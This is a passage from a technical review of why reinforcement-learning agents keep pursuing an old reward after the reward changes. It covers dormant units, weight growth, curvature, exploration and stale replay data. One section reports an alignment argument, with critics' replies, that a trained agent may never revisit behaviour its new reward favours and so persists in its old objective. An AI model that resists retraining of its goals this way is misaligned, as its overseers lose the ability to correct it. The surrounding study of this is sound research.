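
Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily while DQN trained on Atari games, and rose faster with more gradient updates per step. They traced the rise mainly to changing learning targets. In a network classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, the share fell over time when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. In reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded games, the share still rose, but it fell when the researchers also fixed the learning targets. A change of reward changes these targets suddenly.

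Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units impeded new learning. They trained a DQN network with many dormant units to imitate a good agent's network. The DQN network's performance got worse as training went on, while a new network trained on the same task improved steadily.

Dormant units seldom recover. When Sokar and colleagues deleted every unit they found dormant during training, the agent performed as well as before. So an agent can have many dormant units and still be an expert at the old task using only its active ones. If the units were already dormant before the reward changed from red fruit to blue, we should expect the agent to keep collecting red fruit competently at first, then learn to collect blue fruit slowly or incompletely.

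We should expect a different result if the units die after the swap. In the 2024 study of K, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels. In a first phase, which they call erasing, the network became less confident in its old answers. Many updates pushed a unit's z up for all inputs, or down for all of them. Many units went dead because they were pushed down, while units pushed up became purely linear, which also reduces what a network can represent. In a second phase, the network learned the new labels and some of the units recovered. An agent that went through an erasing phase after a swap would lose its preference for red before it learned to prefer blue. If the dead units had also helped it navigate, the agent would appear to fit the new reward poorly.

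The optimiser can make this phase more disruptive. Adam, which is widely used, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues pointed out that the numerator adjusts faster than the denominator, so updates become much too large just after a sudden change. With Adam's usual settings, if gradients grow a hundredfold and stay there, updates are about 6.5 times their normal size ten steps later. In one experiment with reshuffled labels, this left most of the network's units dead. An agent that has trained for longer may have smaller errors just before the reward changes, so its errors may jump by a larger factor, although DQN's optimiser settings reduce this risk.

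Networks seem to lose less plasticity when change is gradual. Lyle and colleagues (2024) reassigned the same total number of labels in batches of different sizes. Changing 1% of the labels at a time hardly affected learning, while larger batches caused steeper declines. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the loss, a network can keep its plasticity through an arbitrarily large change if each step is small enough. These results suggest that a slow inversion, like the one Steinparz and colleagues tried, would cause less loss of plasticity than a sudden one.

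### Features that no longer tell states apart

The last hidden layer of a value network turns each state into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the output layer multiplies them by weights to get values. If two states have nearly the same features, the output layer must give them nearly the same values. The *effective rank* estimates how many independent directions the features use:

$$\text{srank}_\delta = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \geq 1-\delta\right\},$$

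where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the feature matrix in decreasing order, d is the number of features, and δ is usually 0.01. Five features with singular values of 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 4, because the first four make up 99% of the total. If training changes these to 99.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1.

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that the effective rank falls as deep Q-networks train, that it falls sooner with more gradient steps, and that the fall accompanies poor performance. Klein and colleagues add that when agents learn from recorded data, the relationship between rank and performance also depends on the learning rate and the type of unit, and that only a collapse to a very low rank reliably identifies a failing agent.

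Low feature rank should do less harm when the new reward reverses the old one than when it depends on something the old reward ignored. An agent that has learned to seek red fruit and avoid blue must have features that distinguish the two colors, and the reversed reward needs the same distinction. If the new reward instead favors large fruit over small, the agent may have trouble learning it because its features may have lost information about size, which never affected the old reward.

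Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that feature rank alone doesn't determine whether a network can learn a new task. They construct a small network whose features use n − 2 of n possible dimensions, which looks healthy, but whose output weights are all 0. Two of its inputs have identical features but targets of +1 and −1, so their gradients for the output weights cancel. The hidden layer gets no gradient either, because the output weights are 0. The network therefore never learns this task at any learning rate, while a wide enough random network would almost certainly remove nearly all the error in one step.

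The example, which Wang and colleagues call stylised, shows that a network can score well on a measure that ignores the task and still be unable to learn that task. They propose a measure based on the gradient for the new task. In two image and regression benchmarks, this measure was more reliable than rank at ordering saved networks by their ability to learn.

Large values can crowd out useful features. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks on random targets with a constant added, then on new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the second set, because one direction representing the constant had come to dominate their features. Values in reinforcement learning often share a large constant. For example, an agent that earns 1 point per step with γ at 0.99 has values near 100, while the values of its available actions may differ by only a point or two.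 Bordne and Biedenkapp treat runaway value estimates as a specific mechanism that can cause severe plasticity loss.

After a swap, such a network might quickly lower all its values together but take much longer to change the small differences between actions. Those differences determine what the agent does, so the agent would keep collecting red even as the network's overall predictions improved. Multiplying all rewards by ten might also do damage, since it multiplies the shared constant by ten.

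### Large weights and small steps

A network's weights tend to grow as it trains. In networks with layer normalisation, this growth slows learning in a way that is easy to calculate, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*. Multiplying the weights θ of a normalised layer by a positive constant leaves its output unchanged, so only the direction of the weights matters. A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, and the gradient itself also shrinks as the weights grow. The *effective learning rate* is therefore

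$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2} \quad\text{or}\quad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|},$$

where the first form applies to plain gradient descent and the second to optimisers that rescale the gradient to a fixed length.

If the weights triple in length under plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate falls to a ninth. In the red fruit calculation, cutting the step size of 0.1 to a ninth would raise the number of extra updates needed because of the old values from 6.6 to 62. The trained learner would need 331 updates to come within 0.05 of the new value, while a fresh one with the full step size would need 29. The delay can grow with prior training for as long as the weights keep growing.

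Lyle and colleagues trained a network on random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs and changed the labels 500 times. With normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank, and the network did worse on later labels. When they rescaled the weights to their original length after each change, the network kept performing as well as a new one. Rescaling does not change what a normalised network has learned, so this is strong evidence that the size of the weights caused the decline in this network.

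The slowdown can help on the first task. Lyle and colleagues found that agents that learn values need a small effective learning rate to learn some parts of the value function, and that weight growth lowers the rate without anyone planning for it. But the lower rate becomes a handicap when the reward changes. In a sequence of Atari games, an agent whose weights were kept at a fixed length outperformed a freshly initialised Rainbow agent after 400 million frames.

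Large weights can also be slow to change in networks without normalisation. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes an explanation by Dohare and co-workers, in which Adam limits how far a weight can move in each step. If the limit is about 0.001, a weight of 5 needs about 5,000 steps to reach 0, and a weight of 0.5 needs about 500. The same paper notes that weights can also be slow to change when those into and out of a unit are both near 0, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other.

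If the weights change slowly, the agent's old preference should persist until the weights that encode it have moved far enough. The network's features remain intact, so the agent can still find fruit. Abbas and colleagues' Rainbow agent fits this description, since its weights moved much less on later visits to a game even though its error was large. However, the experiment doesn't show that large weights were the reason.

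### Sharp and flat directions

The *curvature* of the loss describes how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose largest eigenvalue measures the loss's sharpness. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, a and b, as follows:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100a^2 + 0.1b^2\right).$$

Gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2/100, because each step overshoots further in the sharp direction a. A safe rate of 0.01 eliminates the error in a in one step but takes about 690 steps to halve the error in b. Sharpness in one direction therefore slows learning in the others.

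In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested whether loss of plasticity comes from learning or from any drift away from the initial weights. They started two copies of a network with the same weights. One copy learned a changing task, and the other took random steps of the same size. They then measured the curvature of the loss on a new task. Curvature rose in both copies, but its largest values grew much faster in the one that had been learning. Updates for different inputs also began to conflict in that copy but not in the other.

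In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) attribute loss of plasticity to a loss of curvature in many directions. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) gives an example from a long series of image-classification tasks. At the start of task 50, the loss function still curved in many directions, but by task 300 it curved in only a few. These accounts are compatible with the findings on sharpness, since a network can have a few very sharp directions and be nearly flat in all the others.

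Sharpness can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues compared the sharpness-aware optimiser with periodic resets in agents learning 11 simulated robot tasks from images. The optimiser raised the average score over the middle half of runs from 213 to 278, while resets raised it to 514. According to Klein and colleagues, resets also outperformed the optimiser on Atari games, even though the reset networks were much sharper.

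The effect of retraining depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction that would change the agent's preference from red to blue. If the loss is flat in that direction, the old preference will persist. If it curves sharply, large unstable steps may destroy the agent's skills as well as its preference.

### Testing one cause at a time

Several of these properties tended to appear in networks that had lost plasticity, so researchers had blamed them for the loss. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested whether any of them was a consistent cause. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks in which an agent sees an image and earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the image's label. The agents differed in their task, images, optimiser and random starting point. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran their arbitrary-target test of plasticity.

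They reasoned that a cause of plasticity loss should have the same kind of relationship with plasticity in every setting, but none of the four properties they examined did. For weight size and the rank of the weight matrices, the sign of the correlation depended on the images. Larger weights accompanied greater loss of plasticity with CIFAR-10 photographs, but slightly less with handwritten digits. For the rank of the features and the number of inactive units, the sign depended on the reward. The correlations were weak, and many settings had none.

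The test rules out each property as the sole explanation, but it doesn't show that any of them is harmless. Later work by Lyle and colleagues explains how a property that does reduce plasticity could still fail the test. Growing weights can damage plasticity, but a network full of dead units passes on no gradient, so its weights stop growing. That network may have smaller weights than a healthier one and learn worse. Across agents, larger weights can then correlate with better learning even though they do harm.

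"Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks" (2024) found that plasticity loss has several independent causes, and that blocking one does not stop the others. In its classification tests, the best combination was layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights, which nearly eliminated the loss of plasticity. In reinforcement learning, however, the penalty interfered with learning, so the experiments combined normalisation with a different way of representing values instead. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from image classifiers to agents.

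In the 2023 experiments, wider networks lost less plasticity, but some loss remained even when the researchers widened a network until it filled the memory of a graphics processor. Networks from later in training took longer to fit new targets, but their learning curves did not level off early at a high error, at least within the 2,000 steps of each test.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing remedies for plasticity loss, records several measures at once, including dormant units, feature rank and gradient size. Yuan, Wang and colleagues say that how to measure plasticity accurately is still an open question.

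### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent can't leave certain regions of weight space once it enters them, which could explain why training fails to repair a damaged network. In one kind of region, some units are frozen, meaning they are saturated for every input. Their incoming weights get no gradient and never change.

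The other kind contains cloned units. If two units in the same layer have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they produce the same output for every input and receive the same error signal. Gradient descent then changes their weights in the same way, so they stay identical, and a layer of 100 units made up of 50 such pairs learns like a layer of 50. Joudaki and colleagues prove that units can remain clones under a weaker condition, in which only certain sums of their weights have to match. The result holds for any data, so a new reward can't separate the clones by itself, and Adam doesn't separate them either.

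They argue that ordinary successful training pushes networks towards these regions. As a network masters a task, its features become fewer and simpler, which helps on that task but leaves more units redundant. Across 40 successive image tasks, the share of dead or duplicate units rose while accuracy fell, in several types of network. This would explain why long training on one reward might make a new reward harder to fit, even if nothing went wrong during that training.

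In practice, the regions may be easy to leave. The proof for clones covers exact copies, and random noise can separate them. In one simple network, a single step with noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start the escape. A larger type of network also escaped but didn't move far. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether an escaped network can learn as well as a new one.

A frozen unit can revive if the agent's inputs change. After a reversal, an agent that still collects red sees much the same states as before, so the new reward will do little to revive frozen units until the agent's behaviour changes. Clones should do less harm in a reversal than in other reward changes, because a pair of clones can change the sign of their output weights together.

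### Slow outputs and damaged features

These mechanisms can cause two kinds of failure. In the first, the features still work but the output layer changes too slowly, so the agent keeps its old predictions and therefore its old behaviour. Suppose the network values moving towards red at 2 points more than moving towards blue, and under the new reward the difference should be −2. While the difference shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5, an agent that always takes the higher-valued action continues to collect red as skilfully as before. Its s_old stays at 1 until the difference passes 0, when it may suddenly switch to blue. Until then, its return does not reflect the improvement in its value estimates.

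If the features fail, every behaviour that relies on them gets worse. In the extreme case, all the units in the last hidden layer are dead, and the network outputs the same values in every state. An agent that always picks the highest value then always makes the same move and ends up against a wall, with an s_old and an s_new of about 0. With less damage, the features might no longer encode distance or distinguish the colours, which would show up as poor fit. Changing the output layer alone can't repair this, because the features no longer contain the information it needs.

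Klein and colleagues report that plasticity loss concentrates in a network's later layers, so a long-trained agent could plausibly have intact features but an output layer that learns slowly. Such an agent would be more likely to persist in its old behaviour. But none of the studies of dormant units, rank, weights or curvature measured how their networks scored on an old objective after the reward changed, so the links from these causes to behaviour are inferred from how each mechanism works.

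A designer could look for the cause of the failure by recording the network's values for red and blue fruit throughout retraining. If the difference between them shrinks slowly while the agent still finds fruit efficiently, the output layer is probably learning slowly. Values that become the same in every state would suggest damaged features. If the difference doesn't shrink at all, the cause is harder to identify, because too little exploration or old data in the replay buffer could have the same effect on a healthy network.

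## Old behaviour that persists for lack of exploration or because of old data

An agent can go on collecting red fruit long after the swap even if its network has not lost plasticity. It gets new data only from the actions it takes, and if it has a replay buffer, it also learns from records made under the old reward. In both cases the delay can grow with the length of the earlier training, so a designer could easily mistake it for loss of plasticity.

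### A preference that takes as long to lose as to gain

The simplest example needs no network. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers come from a formula rather than an experiment. Suppose an agent has one decision to make, red or blue, and stores a single number d, the gap between its preference for red and its preference for blue. It chooses red with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

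so a gap of 0 means even odds. To keep the arithmetic simple, red is worth 1 and blue 0 before the swap, and the values trade places afterwards. The slope of the average reward J with respect to d is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial d} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{red}} - r_{\text{blue}}).$$

At each step, a policy-gradient agent changes d by this slope times a learning rate h. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and approaches 0 as the agent becomes certain, so the stronger the preference, the more slowly it changes. If the steps are small, an agent that starts at even odds and trains for n steps reaches the gap d that satisfies

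$$hn = \int_0^d \frac{dx}{p(x)\,(1-p(x))} = 2d + 2\sinh d.$$

Exactly reversing the reward changes only the sign of the reward difference. The gap then shrinks through the same values at the same speed as it grew, so it takes the same n steps to return to even odds.

| Training before the swap (hn) | Chance of red at the swap | Chance of red halfway back to even odds | Training to choose blue 98.9% of the time | Ratio to a fresh agent |
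|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh agent) | 0.5 | – | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.866 | 0.755 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,100 | 11 |

Agents with 100 and 1,000 units of earlier training behave almost identically at the swap. The first takes about eleven blue fruits in a thousand and the second takes one, yet the second needs ten times as long to lose its preference for red. It still chooses red 99.8% of the time halfway through that period and 98.9% of the time nine tenths of the way through. Its score on the old objective stays near 1 and then drops quickly. The old behaviour therefore lasts longer after more prior training, even though the agent's only weight works perfectly.

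The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and using Adam, which enlarges small gradients, would change them. A real agent also has to estimate the slope from the fruit it eats. Just after the swap, its value function still predicts 1 for red, so every red fruit is worse than predicted and reduces the gap. Once the prediction has fallen to 0, red fruit produces no further change, and the agent learns only from the occasional blue one. The average change in the gap is the same in both cases, but in the second it comes in rare jumps. An agent that picks blue once in a thousand choices has about a 37% chance of picking none in the next thousand.

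The same dependence on rare actions appears in general theory. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study agents that turn stored preferences into probabilities as this one does. The update to each preference is the action's probability times its advantage. For a single repeated choice, they prove that after t steps the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for K actions, c never falls below 1/K. After long training on an old reward, c can be 0.001 or less. The result is only an upper limit, and in the two-action example the delay grows roughly as 1/c rather than 1/c².

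An entropy bonus puts a ceiling on the delay. With a bonus of weight τ, the slope becomes

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{red}} - r_{\text{blue}} - \tau d),$$

so before the swap the gap stops growing at d = 1/τ. If τ is 0.2, the gap never exceeds 5 and the chance of red never exceeds 0.993. After the swap, the agent needs at most about 90 units of training to return to even odds, however long it trained before, partly because the bonus now pushes in the same direction as the reward. In exchange, the agent goes on taking the wrong fruit 0.7% of the time. A much smaller bonus gives no practical protection. With τ at 0.01 the ceiling on the gap is 100, which no agent would reach in a feasible amount of training, so the delay keeps growing almost as if there were no bonus.

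### When the old favourite becomes second best

With only two actions, the agent's old preferred action becomes the worst choice after a reversal, and every update moves the agent away from it. With three or more, the agent can get stuck on an action that is good but not the best. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Suppose an agent almost always takes the second-best action and very occasionally takes a bad one. The bad action pulls the average reward slightly below that of the second-best action, which therefore has a positive advantage. Because the second-best action's probability is close to 1, its preference grows at nearly full speed. The best action has a larger advantage, but its preference barely moves because its probability is tiny.

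In their example, three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Policy gradient needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. Mei and colleagues had earlier started from the same policy with the first two probabilities swapped, and the agent converged quickly.

The starting policy could be the result of long training on a different reward. Suppose an agent always ate red fruit, and the designer then made blue worth 1.0, yellow 0.9 and red 0.1. The agent would soon abandon red but settle on yellow for a long time. Its s_new would be 0.7, but it would not be persisting in the old objective. If the agent had originally been trained to eat yellow, staying on yellow would look like persistence, although the agent would be earning 90% of the available reward. A designer who flips the reward may therefore see faster adaptation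 than one who makes the old behaviour slightly worse than a new alternative.

The agents in these calculations receive the exact average effect of every action, so unlucky sampling does not cause the delay. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task with a chain of states in which the preference for the best action falls at first and stays below the preferences for the other two. Mei and Osband propose ignoring or shrinking the updates from actions with a negative advantage, which removes this problem for agents that store a separate preference for each action. They also construct a case in which the proof fails because states share weights, as in a network.

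### Rewards the agent never meets

Value-learning agents such as DQN respond differently to rewards that are lower than predicted. Suppose an agent has learned accurate values of +1 for red and −1 for blue when the rewards are swapped. If it never acts at random, it eats only red, and its value for red falls towards −1 but never below it. Its value for blue stays at −1 because it never tries blue, so it goes on eating red indefinitely.

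A little random exploration fixes this. With a step size of 0.1 and random actions 10% of the time, the agent tries blue about once in twenty fruits. A single blue fruit raises blue's value from −1 to −0.8, and red's value falls below that after 22 red fruits. The agent switches within a few dozen fruits, whether it trained for a thousand or a million steps before the swap. This fits the experiments of Steinparz and colleagues, in which DQN recovered from a sudden inversion after they shrank its buffer and restarted its exploration.

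If the designer leaves red at +1 and raises blue from −1 to +2, the agent keeps choosing red and getting the same reward, so only a random action can reveal that blue is now better. With the same 10% randomness, the agent must try blue about eleven times, over some 200 fruits, before its estimate of blue's value overtakes red's.

Some writers on AI alignment argue more generally that training changes an agent only in response to rewards it has received, and that the agent's own behaviour determines which rewards those are. A behaviour that would earn more has no effect on the weights until the agent tries it. Meanwhile, smaller rewards for the existing behaviour keep strengthening it. In one of their thought experiments, a strong chess program gets a new reward of 1 whenever it sends its king out undefended in front of enemy pawns, and 0 otherwise. The program learned long ago to protect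 its king, so its practice games never contain the rewarded position. Every reward it records is 0, and it continues to play good chess.

Critics of this argument reply that training a very able agent would require varied, difficult tasks and a lot of exploration, so the agent would usually find the behaviour that earns more reward. They also ask why training would build up behaviour that earns less than an alternative. Defenders answer that it doesn't have to, because the behaviour is already there, and an agent can stop trying new things, either by accident or because it has learned to. They also doubt that exploration will be broad, since most ways of exploring find nothing useful and a capable agent has to be selective.

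For a changed reward, the argument is strongest when the old behaviour earns about the same as before, or when every familiar behaviour earns nothing. The chess program is an example, and so is an agent that keeps visiting a square after the designer has moved the reward elsewhere. Once its value function has learned to expect 0 there, its actions produce no prediction error, and a policy-gradient agent gets no push in any direction until it happens to reach the new square. After a reversal, the old behaviour earns a penalty every time, which pushes the agent away from it. As the two-action example shows, this push can be very weak in an agent that is nearly certain to choose the old action, but it is never zero. The argument therefore supports long persistence better than permanent persistence.

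### Confident mistakes in language models

Language models show the same link between low randomness and repetition, although in an experiment without a reward change. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 20 answers to mathematics problems, some right and some wrong, from each of two models. In each answer they found a 32-token stretch (tokens are words or parts of words) where the model was nearly certain of what came next, and another where it was unsure. They then had the model continue 64 times from just before each stretch.

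When the 8-billion-weight model restarted a wrong answer from a confident stretch, 3.2% of its continuations reached the right answer, compared with 15.9% from an uncertain stretch. For the 4-billion-weight model, the figures were 7.0% and 16.3%. Continuations from the confident stretches also overlapped far more with one another. When the original answer was right, the larger model's continuations succeeded more often from confident stretches (62.5%) than from uncertain ones (41.8%).

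If a developer changed the reward for such a model, it would be least likely to produce an alternative worth rewarding where its habits are most confident. Penalising the old behaviour may not solve the problem either. Yeo and colleagues prove that when an update penalises a chosen token, the probability it loses shifts towards alternatives that were already likely, and the distribution over those alternatives becomes more concentrated or stays the same. A penalty may therefore move an agent to its second habit rather than to the best new action. The proof covers a single update at a single point in the text, not a whole training run.

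### Robots whose actions become less varied

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as how hard to drive each joint. PPO typically draws each action from a bell curve centred on the network's output. The spread of the curve, σ, determines how much the robot explores and often shrinks during training.

Grieco and colleagues prove that the network also becomes harder to train as the spread σ shrinks. If certain averages stay finite and well behaved, the typical size of the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ, and the sharpness of the loss at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ fell from 1 to 0.1, gradients would grow at least tenfold and sharpness at least a hundredfold, and the largest stable learning rate would shrink to about a hundredth of its earlier value. The loss also curves appreciably in fewer directions, and their number falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the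 batch size.

In the two-action example, near-certainty made the gradient vanish, but here it makes the gradient explode, because when the bell curve is very narrow, even a small shift of its centre greatly changes the probability of each action the robot has just tried. Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Over 30 runs, the gradient grew slightly faster than 1/σ and the sharpness grew at about 1/σ², both close to the theoretical minimum rates.

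Grieco and colleagues also tested whether known remedies for plasticity loss work by keeping σ up. On the ant with changing friction, σ collapsed at the same time as standard PPO's performance. An agent with a tuned optimiser and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, kept σ higher and kept walking. The researchers then trained standard PPO without the penalty but forced σ to follow the schedule recorded from the regularised agent. It did about as well as the regularised agent. The two were also equivalent over 100 runs when the researchers removed the randomness from the final policies.

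In another test, Grieco and colleagues kept standard PPO's shrinking σ and lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. Smaller steps can evidently keep an agent stable without making it adaptable. They conclude that σ fully explains why several popular remedies work. That's a strong claim to draw from one benchmark, though the copied schedule is good evidence for it there.

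In their last experiment, they trained the simulated arm for 5,000 iterations to reach target positions, then locked its base joint and trained it for 500 more. Agents whose σ they reset to 1 when they locked the joint solved the new task within 100 iterations, and a stronger entropy bonus also helped. On a real arm with 50 targets, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average, compared with −0.009 to −0.013 for policies trained with various entropy bonuses and no reset. They tested only one trained policy per method on the real arm, so the evidence about training comes mainly from the 30 simulated runs.

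Locking a joint changes the robot's body but not the reward, so this test, like the one with changing friction, can't show whether an agent persists in an old objective. The reset also doesn't show whether the arm adapted slowly because it explored too little or because its network had lost plasticity, since raising σ makes the arm try more varied movements and also makes the network easier to train. Still, a designer who sees a PPO robot adapt slowly should check σ before concluding that the network is damaged.

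### Old rewards in the replay buffer

An agent with a replay buffer can explore widely and still learn the wrong values. Suppose the buffer holds 1 million records, red changes from +1 to −1, and the agent eats both colours equally often before and after the swap. After m new steps, the average reward stored for red is

$$\bar r_{\text{red}} = \frac{(1{,}000{,}000 - m)(+1) + m(-1)}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1 - \frac{2m}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

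and the average for blue is the negative of that. The averages change sign only after 500,000 steps. Until then, an agent that fits its buffer perfectly still values red above blue. A more plastic network would not help, since it would fit the misleading averages just as well.

The delay grows with prior training up to 500,000 steps, as it does for a learner that averages every reward it has received. An agent that trained for 200,000 steps, for example, needs 200,000 new records to balance the old ones. After more than 500,000 steps of prior training, the buffer starts discarding old records before the new ones have balanced them, so the delay stays at 500,000 steps. An experimenter who compared agents with 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 steps of prior training would therefore see adaptation time rise steadily, and could mistake this for progressive loss of plasticity. If the delay stopped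 growing at longer training, that would suggest the buffer was the cause instead.

Some agents make the problem worse by replaying records with large prediction errors more often. Once the value for red has reached −1, a new record of eating red has an error of 0 and an old one has an error of 2, so the agent would keep replaying the old ones. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that transitions from before a change often have larger errors once the value function has adapted, and that prioritising them can reduce performance.

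Emptying the replay buffer greatly sped up DQN's recovery in Luo's experiment, so old data can slow relearning considerably in practice. PPO keeps no replay buffer and should be less affected. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two kinds of task with flipped rewards: a lunar lander with two landing pads, where the better pad changes, and a small grid where the agent has to pick up one of two boxes. PPO had the highest average return on the lander with discrete actions and matched the best method on the version with continuous actions. But it failed to learn the box task, so avoiding old data did not guarantee success.

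Störck and colleagues point out that old information also survives in the network's weights, in its values for states that the agent no longer visits. Their remedy picks states at random and moves their values slightly towards a neutral baseline. If each step removes 1% of the difference, a value that receives no other updates moves halfway to the baseline in 69 steps. The method improved on plain DQN or SAC in all six of their changing environments, three of which changed the physics rather than the reward. It had the best average rank of all the methods, but PPO was a close second and the difference was not statistically significant.

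Throwing away all the old data is wasteful if most of it is still correct. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) analyses an environment that changes at known times, with only a small share f of the rewards and transition probabilities changing each time. Its algorithm chooses how much history to use for each reward separately. It starts with the newest data, adds older periods one by one, and stops when no single average reward is consistent with all the estimates. For small enough f, it needs data from only about 1/f past periods, or 20 if 5% of the entries change each time. The proof assumes the agent keeps observing every action in every state with some minimum probability, so it does not cover agents that fail to explore.

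### A reward that changes in one place

Several studies have changed the reward at a single place and then restricted what the agent could see. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, called Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two goals, and reaching either one ends the episode. In the first phase, the near goal gives a reward of 4 and the far one gives 2, and the agent trains until it has learned to head for the near goal from almost everywhere. In the second phase, the near goal's reward drops to 1, and the agent starts only inside a zone around that goal that it can't leave, so it can discover the lower reward but can't revisit the rest of the environment. In the third phase, it can start anywhere again.

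Van Seijen and colleagues designed the test to find out whether agents that learn a model of their environment use it to plan. The test also suits the study of retraining because the dynamics stay the same and there is a fresh agent for comparison. They measured how much training an agent wasted in the third phase by weighting each training step by the share of test episodes in which the agent failed to reach the far goal in time.

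| Task and agent | Fresh agent (thousand steps) | Agent trained on the old reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 | 0.58 |
| Grid, Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 | 0.50 |
| Grid, model that predicts five steps ahead | 34.51 | 34.77 | 1.01 |
| Grid, one-step model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, Sarsa | 12.55 | 7.30 | 0.58 |
| Mountain Car, MuZero (best setting) | 15.21 | 2.24 | 0.15 |

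Sarsa and Q-learning learn action values directly from experience. MuZero is a deep network that learns a model and uses it to search through possible moves. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.42 for MuZero's five other settings. Earlier training on the old reward therefore helped almost every agent, including MuZero. The ratios make the trained agents look somewhat better than they were, because they exclude the steps those agents spent near the changed goal in the second phase. The study also didn't vary the length of the earlier training, so it doesn't show whether longer training would eventually have turned the benefit into a handicap.

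Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, also tested the agents from starting points all over the environment during the second phase. Agents that stored everything in tables showed both persistence and poor fit. Sarsa still headed for the near goal and collected a reward of 1 instead of 4, because its values elsewhere had not changed. Two agents that planned with a model mostly moved back and forth and earned 0. One updated the value of only the state it was in, and the other used a model that predicted two steps ahead, which built the old policy into its predictions. Only an agent that used a one-step model and updated randomly chosen states found the new best policy.

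Sarsa received more reward than the two dithering agents because the near goal still gave some reward. A designer who looked only at the new reward would have ranked Sarsa above them, even though it was still pursuing the old objective.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep agents that learn their models from a replay buffer, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. When the agents kept their buffers, DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate the reward at the changed target, and both agents still performed poorly in the third phase, when they could move freely. When the researchers emptied the buffer at each change and refilled it with random episodes, the model learned the correct reward at the changed target but forgot the rewards everywhere else. The agents failed to adapt in the second phase either way.

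Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, avoid this dilemma by changing which records the buffer deletes. When a new record arrives and its neighbourhood is full, their buffer deletes the oldest record from nearby states instead of the oldest overall. They identify nearby states with a small network trained at the start on random movement. In the arm task, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the changed target at the end of the second phase, when the true value was 1. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted about 1 but no longer predicted the reward at the other target correctly. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1 and kept its other predictions.

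The figure of 2.5 is halfway between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1, as it would be if the model had averaged equal numbers of old and new records. It is also above 2, the reward at the other target, so an agent that planned perfectly with this model could still prefer the changed target. The average would fall below 2 only if more than two thirds of the records of the changed target were new.

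Local forgetting also worked in two simpler tasks. In an 8 by 8 grid, it needed about 25,600 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million and did well for a time before declining. In all these tasks, the reward changed in one region and exploration was easy. The DreamerV2 agent with local forgetting came close to the best possible return after the change, so a network of that design could fit the new reward given suitable data.

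## Interventions that tell the explanations apart

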